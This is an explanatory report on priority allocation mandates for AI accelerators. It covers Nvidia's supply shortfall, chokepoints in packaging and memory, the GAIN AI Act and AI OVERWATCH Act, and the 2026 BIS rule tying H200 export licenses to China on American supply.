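# Priority allocation mandates for AI chips and their effects on compute governance

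## What is a priority allocation mandate, and why are AI chips rationed at all?

A priority allocation mandate is a legal rule that puts some buyers ahead of others for a scarce good, or fixes the share each may have. Governments have imposed such rules on metals in wartime and on medical supplies in a pandemic. Members of the US Congress have proposed one for AI accelerators (AI chips), the data-center processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has also made American supply a condition of selling some of these chips to China. Most rules of this sort have an effect only when orders exceed supply, as they do for accelerators.

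Nvidia, the largest seller, is the clearest case. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, chief financial officer Colette Kress said customers' forecasts implied that sales would double in the next fiscal year, roughly calendar 2027. Nvidia expected sales to grow by about 70% because it could not get enough supply. If this year's sales are 100, customers want 200 and Nvidia can deliver 170, or about 85% of what they want. The buyers of the other 30 must wait or go elsewhere. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that in November the company raised its growth forecast to about 75%, which would narrow the gap slightly if demand had not changed.

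These figures are revenues, so their growth reflects price increases as well as extra chips. Forecasts can also overstate demand, because a buyer who expects to get less than it asks for has reason to ask for more than it needs. For a legal rule, only documented orders that a seller has not filled, or cannot fill, within normal delivery times count as backlog. Nvidia's gap of 30 is probably larger than its backlog by that definition, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

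### How an accelerator gets made, and where the shortage sits

Nvidia and the other big accelerator designers, AMD, Google and Amazon, own no chip factories. Each sends its designs to a foundry, a contract chipmaker that prints them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, the advanced generations of chipmaking that accelerators use.

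An AI accelerator needs fast memory beside its logic die. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the kind it uses, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then connects the memory to the logic die. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI, this step is necessary because conventional packaging does not provide enough connections between logic and memory. TSMC also controls essentially all CoWoS capacity.

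Every accelerator needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one limits total output. Which input is scarcest has changed over time, and in late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimated that the four big designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. AI chip designers could therefore bid logic capacity away from phones and laptops, but there was almost no spare packaging or memory to go with it.

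The packaging shortage eased during 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, citing the market research firm TrendForce, projects CoWoS capacity reaching 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and the shortfall narrowing from about 20% to about 10%. Meanwhile, logic manufacturing capacity became tighter. By September, TSMC was short of 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer capacity as well as packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of all three, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

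Memory looks like the tightest input in late 2026. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in one year. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity, and stacking capacity is growing far more slowly than the price. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation with buyers by August. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of chip designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

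A soaring price is good evidence of scarcity, but it does not prove that memory alone is limiting output. When an analyst on the August call asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to rank the constraints, he declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged." Huang also said that buyers must secure land, power and a building for their accelerators, often two or three years ahead. Priority access to chips does little for a buyer without a powered building to put them in.

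This limits what a mandate can do. A US rule addressed to Nvidia reorders the queue for Nvidia's finished accelerators. It does not increase the supply of wafers or memory stacks, or change the earlier queues in Taiwan and South Korea, where chip designers compete for those parts.

### How sellers ration without a mandate

If price alone determined who got accelerators, Nvidia would raise it until buyers wanted only as many chips as it could ship. Its prices are going up, with increases due to take effect early in fiscal 2028. But the company also told investors to expect its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, to fall from 75% to between 72% and 73% that year because memory is costing it more. A seller that relied on price to match demand to supply would see its margin widen in a shortage. Nvidia's is narrowing, so price only partly determines who gets chips,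 and Nvidia's customers must also be ranked in some other way.

Much of this rationing happens through long contracts. In August Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between then and mid-2028. OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware (operators measure large AI sites by the electricity they draw), with deployments running through 2030. Buyers of this size reserve chips before they are made, so a new buyer with cash in 2027 will be bidding for what is left.

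One might expect those buyers to pay in advance for their place, roughly as Nvidia does with its own suppliers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. Nvidia's commitments for memory alone rose to $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November, its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Few rival designers can match that, so Nvidia's reservations ration capacity among designers before any finished chip exists.

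Nvidia helps finance some of its customers. It has given certain customers with investment-grade credit longer to pay for large purchases that ship over several quarters. To support weaker borrowers, it has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and is guaranteeing part of the credit behind nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for one of them. For some neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out accelerators, it promises to pay for part of a new data center's capacity so that lenders will finance the rest. Labs that rely on Nvidia's financial support should account for about a quarter of its business next year.

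The remaining possible factor is the seller's own choice of customers. Kress described Nvidia as a neutral partner to every neocloud and every government buyer, and the company's figures don't show it delivering late to customers it dislikes. But by deciding whose credit to support, Nvidia partly decides who can place a firm order at all. Nobody on the August call asked how Nvidia chooses whose order ships first, and the company didn't explain it.

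TSMC makes similar choices one step up the supply chain. Chen reported that it had adjusted its allocation during the third quarter and that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design unit, had gained 3-nanometer capacity. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, relayed a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD will gain packaging share in 2027 at Nvidia's expense. Private companies therefore already run a priority system for accelerators, using criteria they mostly don't disclose, and a mandate would override only some of their decisions.

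### The forms a mandate can take

How much a mandate overrules depends on its form. The five forms below recur in laws and proposals on chips and in older controls on other goods, and rules often combine them.

| Form | Who benefits | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | A group that the law names, such as domestic buyers | The seller's plan to sell to someone outside the group | Reorders the queue |
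| Priority rating | Whoever holds an order that the government has marked | The marking of the order | Reorders the queue |
| Fixed quota | Each use or user, up to its allotment | A government order dividing the supply | Fixes quantities |
| Reserved share | A group or purpose for which the seller must hold stock back | A rule or order in force before the buyers appear | Fixes one quantity and leaves the rest open |
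| Export cap | No buyer by name; whoever would have lost out to the restricted buyers | Exports reaching a ceiling | Fixes a maximum for some buyers |

The results can differ widely. Suppose a seller can ship 100 accelerators this quarter but has orders for 150: 90 from American cloud companies, 10 for a US military program, 20 from a Japanese company and 30 from a Chinese one.

A right of first refusal for Americans against China, the model for the proposed GAIN AI Act, requires the seller to offer the chips to American buyers before shipping any to the Chinese company. Americans want 100, so the Chinese buyer will probably get nothing. But if the rule covers only sales to China, the seller may still ship 20 chips to Japan and leave American orders for 20 chips waiting.

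A priority rating under the Defense Production Act of 1950 would move the 10 military chips to the front of the queue. The seller could divide the other 90 as it pleased, and the rating would not stop it from selling some to China, although export controls are a separate obstacle.

Under a fixed quota, the seller has no say in who gets its chips. Officials might allot 70 chips to the cloud companies, 10 to the military and 20 to Japan. They would need to know a lot about what each user could do with its chips. The War Production Board had to learn this about users of American steel, copper and aluminum in the Second World War. A reserved share is less demanding for officials. They might require the seller to hold 15 chips for universities and let it sell the other 85 to anyone, but the 15 could sit idle if the universities can't afford them.

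An export cap is the crudest of the five. If no more than 10 of 100 chips may go to China, the seller can send the other 90 anywhere else, and no American company has a claim to any of them. Unlike first refusal and priority ratings, a cap still binds when chips are plentiful, since the right to buy first gives no advantage once anyone can get chips.

Domestic priority and defense priority are different rules and can conflict, though people often confuse them because both favor Americans over foreigners in the easy cases. Domestic priority depends on who or where the buyer is, so an American cloud company that wants accelerators for a shopping assistant has the same priority as the Pentagon. Defense priority depends on what the order is for. The cloud company's commercial order then falls behind the military one, and an ally's military order can also move ahead of it if the US government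 agrees to rate the ally's order. In the example above, the American cloud companies gain the most under domestic priority and lose the most under defense priority. Military need is therefore a much better argument for a priority rating than for a preference for all American buyers.

### Where mandates fit in compute governance

Priority rules also bear on the wider project of compute governance, which means governing AI through control or knowledge of computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account, which divides the project into three functions. Visibility is the ability to track and assess who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to make developers comply with rules, for instance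 by cutting off violators' chip supply.

Hardware suits these purposes, in their view, because of four properties that data and algorithms largely lack:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas a file, once out, is very hard to call back.
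- It is quantifiable. Officials can measure, report and verify computing power. US export rules already do so with a metric for each chip, total processing performance.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. A handful of companies dominate several of the steps, so a government that can influence those few can influence nearly everyone downstream.

The last of these properties, the small number of suppliers, would make accelerators easy to govern, but it also causes the shortage because those suppliers cannot expand quickly enough to meet demand. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly even when buyers offer much more money, and the memory market of 2026 fits this description well.

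A priority mandate is an allocation tool on its face, but a narrower one than these researchers had in mind. The uses of allocation they list include speeding up beneficial kinds of AI relative to others, spreading development within and across countries, and changing the overall pace of progress. Domestic priority does a version of the second, since it moves chips between countries, but it applies regardless of what the buyer will build. Defense priority does depend on purpose, but the test is only whether an order serves national defense, not whether a system is safe.

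Mandates can indirectly affect the other two functions. A rule based on sellers' backlogs gives officials a reason to demand their order books, which would show who is about to acquire large amounts of computing power. Whether officials would collect these records in a usable form depends on how Congress or the Commerce Department drafts the rule.

Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which uses of compute were desirable, and several of them worked at OpenAI, a very large buyer of accelerators. They also warned that governing through hardware could concentrate power and push countries targeted by controls to evade them or build their own supply chains.

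## What would the GAIN AI Act require of chip sellers?

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, is the clearest attempt so far to give American buyers a legal right of first refusal on AI chips. To get a license to export these chips to China or another country of concern, a seller would have to certify that Americans had the chance to buy them first and that no American order was running late. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) led the effort. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of a defense bill, but it never became law.

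The GAIN AI Act has several versions. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a draft with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors that the Senate Banking Committee published.

### An export of 10,000 chips, step by step

Suppose an American chip designer wants to sell 10,000 accelerators to a Chinese cloud company. Each is a slowed-down model with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,300. TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The chip's performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, is 2.9. It exchanges data with its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second.

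The bill covers any data-center chip that meets at least one of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, a bandwidth to other chips of 1,100, or a sum of the two of 1,700

It also covers chips that already appear in the advanced-chip categories of the Commerce Department's export control list, and close equivalents.

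The imaginary chip is too slow to meet any of the processing tests, but its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the threshold. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China, was in a similar position. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported that the act would cover the H20 through thresholds like memory bandwidth.

The seller therefore needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would still need one to ship to the buyer's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the requirement also applies when a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a country of concern.

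Before applying for an export license, the seller must give public notice of the chips and allow Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them. Suppose the seller has 10,000 chips, and a university asks for 500 on day 5 and a neocloud asks for 4,000 on day 15. Neither has to buy the whole lot. Each has 15 business days from its own request to take "material steps" toward the purchase, a phrase Commerce would have to clarify in guidance. The university signs a purchase order in time. The neocloud has until day 30, six weeks after the notice, but its lender backs out. Commerce would also have to write the conditions under which a seller may go ahead after a request fails like this. Under any sensible version of those conditions, the seller would still have 9,500 chips for the Chinese buyer.

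If Americans had asked for 14,000 chips instead, the seller would have chosen which American buyers to supply, because the bill gives officials no power to pick one over another.

The seller must also certify three things about the rest of its business:

- It has no current backlog of American requests for this chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply.
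- It cannot reasonably foresee that making and exporting the chips will cause such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for Americans, in the 12 months after the export.
- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms for the chip than it gives Americans.

The condition on prices applies to all foreign buyers, so a special discount for a Japanese customer could cost the seller its Chinese license.

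Now suppose an American cloud company has ordered 50,000 of the seller's newest accelerators, which need the same advanced packaging as the slowed-down chips, and delivery is months behind the industry's normal schedule. That order is a backlog, so the seller cannot truthfully certify that it has none, and Commerce must deny any application without the certificate. The seller would lose the whole Chinese sale, including the 9,500 chips that no American buyer wanted. A late order for 50 chips would have the same effect, because the definition of a backlog has no minimum size.

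The backlog test would therefore probably matter more than the notice. An American company with a late order would block the sale without having to respond to the notice. The right of first refusal would help only buyers who have not yet ordered or whose orders are on time.

Commerce could still deny a license on other grounds, even if the seller has a valid certificate. Officials might not check the certificate beforehand. The seller certifies its own compliance, and the bill relies on record-keeping rules and penalties for misrepresentation to deter false statements.

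### What counts as a backlog

The bill accepts a purchase order, an enforceable contract or any other ordinary commercial document that gives the quantity, price and delivery time. It measures lateness against "commercially standard production and delivery lead times."

On a strict reading, Nvidia might not qualify while the shortage lasts. The 12-month forecast must reflect what a company has told its investors. Nvidia would find it awkward to certify that it foresees no delays in filling American orders while telling shareholders to expect a supply bottleneck until at least January 2028.

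A seller could keep its legal backlog close to zero by declining orders or quoting distant delivery dates. A customer whom Nvidia turns away has no documented order, and a customer who accepts a delivery date in 2028 has an order that is on schedule.

The bill also does not specify whose lead times determine what is "commercially standard", or as of what date, so a worsening shortage could make the legal backlog disappear. If accelerators normally arrive 20 weeks after an order, an American customer who has been waiting for 40 weeks is part of a backlog. If the shortage is worse two years later and every seller quotes 52 weeks, a customer who has waited 40 weeks would no longer count, even though the actual backlog has grown. In a market with one dominant seller, that seller's own delivery times would largely become the standard.

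The clause on production capacity partly makes up for this because it does not depend on lead times. When packaging and memory lines are full, making a new chip for China uses capacity that could have gone to a chip for an American buyer, however long the normal wait. But the bill does not define "critical" capacity, and chips already in a warehouse use no production capacity.

The bill could therefore impose something close to an export ban during a shortage, or about six weeks of paperwork, depending on the regulations Commerce must write within 90 days of the law taking effect. Commerce could solve the lead-time problem fairly easily by measuring delays against a fixed number of weeks or against delivery times in some past year, but the bill does not require it to.

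### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would also exempt any "trusted United States person", a company that Commerce has approved, from two existing license requirements for chips going to countries that are not of concern. The exemption would apply only if the company owns and controls the chips once they are running. An approved American cloud company could then equip its own data center in the Persian Gulf, for example, without applying for a license for each shipment.

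To qualify, a company would need physical security and cybersecurity measures against smuggling, and an annual audit or attestation. It also could not place most of its computing power outside the United States. The bill measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), not the number of chips, which matters when a company owns both old and new chips. For example, a company with 150,000 older chips at home (TPP of 16,000 each) and 100,000 newer chips abroad (TPP of 40,000 each) would not qualify, because about 62% of its computing power is overseas even though 60% of its chips are in the United States.

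In addition, no more than 10% of the company may belong to "any entity" that resides or mainly does business in a country of concern. The drafters may have meant a combined limit of 10%, but the wording could also allow two unrelated Chinese investors to hold 9% each. Commerce would presumably have to decide which reading applies.

None of the listed conditions limits who may rent the chips. A trusted company would have to keep control of its chips abroad, but it could still sell computing time on them to a Chinese customer unless Commerce added a rule against it or other export controls applied.

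The exemption has little to do with which buyers get chips first. It probably made the bill easier for large cloud companies to support, since they own data centers in many countries.

### How the three versions differ

Banks and Warren filed an earlier text as an amendment in September 2025 (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, drafted a House companion to the Senate bill in a print dated October 30 (U.S. House of Representatives, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

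| | September amendment | Senate Banking Committee text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a license | To all countries outside three groups, mostly allies and partners | To buyers with a location, headquarters or parent in a country of concern | Same as the Senate text |
| Exports that trigger American priority | To countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries that host or intend to host their military or intelligence facilities | Same exports as need a license | Same as the Senate text |
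| Chips | Those above the density or bandwidth thresholds, whatever their market | Adds a TPP threshold of 4,800 and the control-list categories; data-center chips only | Same as the Senate text |
| Notice to Americans | 15 business days, with price and quantity | 15 business days, contents up to Commerce | 15 days |
| Definition of backlog | None | Documented requests that are late by commercial standards | Nearly the same |
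| Trusted-company exemption | None | Yes, with a preference for suppliers that support US chipmaking | Yes, without that preference |
| Deadline for regulations | 90 days | 90 days | 120 days |

The September text covered the most countries. It would have required a license for a sale to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, but a certificate about American buyers only if the country met the test for hosting foreign bases. The director of national intelligence would have applied that test, and Djibouti, which has a Chinese naval base, is an obvious candidate. The later texts use a fixed list of countries under a US arms embargo, a group of countries under broader sanctions, and Hong Kong and Macau. They cover fewer places but also apply to facilities elsewhere that are owned by companies from those places, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia falls under the priority rule.

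The September text also covered more kinds of chips. It had no exception for chips outside data centers, so it could have applied to some powerful gaming graphics cards. Nvidia complained that the act would restrict competition in any industry that uses mainstream chips, a fair criticism of the September text but a weak one of the later versions.

The September text was also stricter because it left backlog undefined. Any unfilled American order might have counted, even one not yet due, and a seller with a healthy order book always has unfilled orders.

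The House and Senate texts cover the same countries and chips, but they differ on what makes two chips "comparable." The Senate version bases this on shared production or supply, so a late order for the newest accelerator can block the export of an older one. The House text does not define the word, so Nvidia could argue that a slowed-down chip is not comparable to its best one, although the House test for lost production capacity might still stop the sale.

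### Passage in the Senate and removal from the final law

Sponsors of other bills often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Senate passed its fiscal year 2026 version, which included GAIN AI, on October 9, 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

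Those 77 votes were for an entire defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the chip provision had no separate vote because it was in the manager's package, a bundle of amendments that Senate leaders considered noncontroversial. It is also unclear which text passed. Shortly before the vote, Transformer was still describing a rule that applied to countries hosting an adversary's base, which matches the September amendment. The Banking Committee's more careful draft, which closely resembles the late-October House text, was therefore probably a later revision that the Senate never voted on.

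Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, opposed the provision. Nvidia told *National Review* that the provision was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist." David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators to drop it, arguing that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales.

The bill's supporters included two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* also listed Microsoft as a backer. Microsoft stood to gain as a large American buyer, and later also from the trusted-company exemption. Transformer found that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal position. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought they were afraid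 of Nvidia, which could "move you to the back of the line." That is an advocate's guess about their motives, but Nvidia does have that power over its customers.

Much of the debate was about whether there was a chip shortage. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought that waits of several months might be normal for advanced chips, and that a shortage of rented computing power did not prove a shortage of chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that Nvidia had had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have been one fewer for customers elsewhere.

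Nvidia's own forecasts have since shown that Allen was mostly right, at least about its newest products. Nvidia also argued, more narrowly, that selling H20s did not affect its ability to supply other chips. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered that H20s used the same components and factories as the chips for Americans, so Nvidia could make more of the better chips instead. McGrail's argument is stronger for new production because packaging and memory were so scarce in 2025. Nvidia's argument holds only for H20s it had already made.

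The provision did not pass the House. The House's own defense bill had nothing similar, and the Senate's bill, S. 2296, stalled at the House clerk's desk. LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) lists it as "held" there on November 12, meaning that the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. Negotiators then agreed on a compromise without GAIN AI, MeriTalk reported. That compromise became law on December 18, 2025, as Public Law 119-60, through a different bill, S. 1071, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

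*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Banks blamed Nvidia at a Senate hearing in December 2026, telling Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. It also reports that the White House backed Nvidia's campaign. The $5 million is Banks's figure, but Nvidia and Sacks had both publicly opposed the bill well before the negotiators met.

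### The chip provisions of the 2027 defense bill

Banks and Warren introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on April 30, 2026. Commerce had already included a version of priority for American buyers in its January rule on chip sales to China, and Banks's office credited GAIN AI for that. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, endorsed the new bill partly because it would put American orders ahead of Chinese ones.

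It would do so less directly than GAIN AI. The Commerce Department, not the seller, would have to certify that a license will not reduce the availability of chips to Americans, including major components such as high-bandwidth memory, and that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. Commerce would send both certifications, its analysis and a copy of the license application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving the license.

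If the hypothetical seller of 10,000 chips applied under this bill, Americans would receive no notice and have no claim to the chips. Officials would judge the effect on American supply without a backlog test. This would close the loophole over lead times and prevent the seller from influencing the result by managing its backlog, but it would give an administration that wanted to approve a sale considerable discretion. Congress would have at least a month to object.

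The bill would also ban the most powerful chips outright, which GAIN AI's operative provisions did not do. The introduced text sets the ban's main threshold at 21,000 TPP, more than four times the 4,800 that would bring a chip under GAIN AI, with lower thresholds for models that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation even if no American buyer wanted the chips.

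In July, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the measure was in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. This version still had a supply test, which required Commerce to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips would not undermine US supply or divert global foundry capacity. But the announcement was premature. The Armed Services Committee had reported the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), on June 15. The chip measures were in a manager's amendment to it, and Democrats had just voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to a news item that Banks's office reposted, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House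 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The same amendment had two companion measures:

- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In the negotiated form that Faisal described in December, allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

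Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of December 5, the leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

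The fiscal 2027 bill will therefore probably contain chip controls, but no published version of them has included GAIN AI's right of first refusal. It is less certain whether the weaker supply test will survive. Faisal's account of the deal covers the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales, the 30-day window for Congress, and new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, but not a certification about American supply.

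## What happened when American supply became a condition of selling chips to China?

Congress never enacted the GAIN AI Act, but a weaker rule putting American buyers first took effect by regulation on January 15, 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, had applied a presumption of denial to applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. Under the new rule, BIS would consider each application on its merits if the seller certified, among other things, that the sale would not leave American buyers short.

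By May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, but by November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped sending more. The supply conditions probably had little to do with either outcome.

### What the seller had to certify

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The chip is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line but six times as powerful as the other American chips that China could legally buy, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls.

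The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule. It covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips above the same TPP limit.

The chips must ship from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each one must first go to the US, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch. The US also collects a 25% tariff when the chips arrive. Trump had announced that Washington would take 25% of the revenue, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect it, since US law forbids charging for export licenses. BIS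 still presumes denial of license applications for chips shipped to China directly from other countries and for chips going to Chinese companies' data centers outside China.

The rule has three conditions on American supply:

- The exports must not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" that US customers place for chips they will use at home, "taking into account normal lead times."
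- Their production must not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

The first condition protects American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, so a seller breaks it if selling H200s delays an American order for Blackwells. But the GAIN AI Act would have been much stricter. Under its backlog test, a single late American order could block an export whatever the reason for the delay, while a seller breaks the BIS condition only if the export causes the delay. If Nvidia already has finished H200s in a warehouse, it can argue that selling them to China does not delay any American order for Blackwells.

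American buyers also get no notice of a sale and no chance to claim the chips. An American cloud company that wants accelerators for a data center in Norway gets no protection, because the rule counts only orders for use in the United States.

BIS did not define "normal lead times," so in a worsening shortage the phrase has the same weakness as GAIN AI's "commercially standard" delivery times.

The condition on foundry capacity has a different gap, because it omits high-bandwidth memory, which is probably the scarcest input. An H200 made for China could use memory that would otherwise go into an American customer's chip, even if no foundry capacity were diverted. The condition on delays might still apply if BIS could trace a late American order to that use of memory.

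### How BIS can check a certificate

Sellers have to provide supporting data, and BIS has promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what they certify. It can use "any methods it deems appropriate," so it could demand Nvidia's entire order book and compare promised delivery dates with actual ones, or it could read a spreadsheet that Nvidia prepared and accept it.

In its paperwork estimate, BIS predicted 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies produce these estimates by formula, so they are weak evidence of what BIS expected. Still, 17 minutes is too short to show that a sale won't disturb global foundry capacity. ArentFox Schiff expected collecting the information to be a real burden for applicants.

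A seller can qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit the certificate before the chips leave the country. BIS could therefore approve a license before the seller had certified anything about American supply, so approvals do not show that any seller had met the conditions.

### The 50% cap in numbers

The rule's introduction describes the cap in terms of shipments, while its binding text uses total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip model, the limit is the same either way, since every unit has the same TPP. If American users have received 1 million H200s since the chip went on sale, China can receive up to 500,000.

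BIS approved 879,868 chips for export. The approvals cover two products, the H200 and the MI325X, and each has to pass the test separately. If the chips were all one product, the seller would need to have shipped about 1.76 million to American users before it could export them all.

Suppose the approvals covered 780,000 H200s and 100,000 MI325Xs, an invented split. Nvidia would need US shipments of 1.56 million H200s, and AMD would need 200,000 MI325Xs. If AMD had shipped only 120,000 in the United States, it could send 60,000 to China. It could not ship the other 40,000 on its licenses, however many H200s Americans had bought.

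Chipmakers had asked to export far more, about 3.44 million chips. Exporting that many would require US shipments of nearly 6.9 million, probably more than American customers have ever bought of these two models. The cap would therefore have blocked a large part of the requested exports if the companies had tried to ship them all.

The cap does little to protect anyone waiting for chips now, because it counts US shipments from the product's launch up to the date of the application. A seller that shipped 1 million chips to Americans in 2024 and 2025 could make 500,000 more in 2026 and send all of them to China without exceeding the cap. Only the conditions on delays and foundry capacity could prevent this.

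The cap works well at stopping companies from designing chips just for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero. It also keeps China's legal purchases of any one model to half of what American users have received.

### What happened to the approved chips

On December 19, 2025, four weeks before the rule took effect, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS eventually approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

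No chips shipped to China for months. On February 24, a Commerce enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May, Reuters found that Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip but that none had received any. BIS's records from that month list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped."

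Deliveries had started by July 14, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said there had been "very few" and called the quantity, including deliveries to Hong Kong, "trivial," according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

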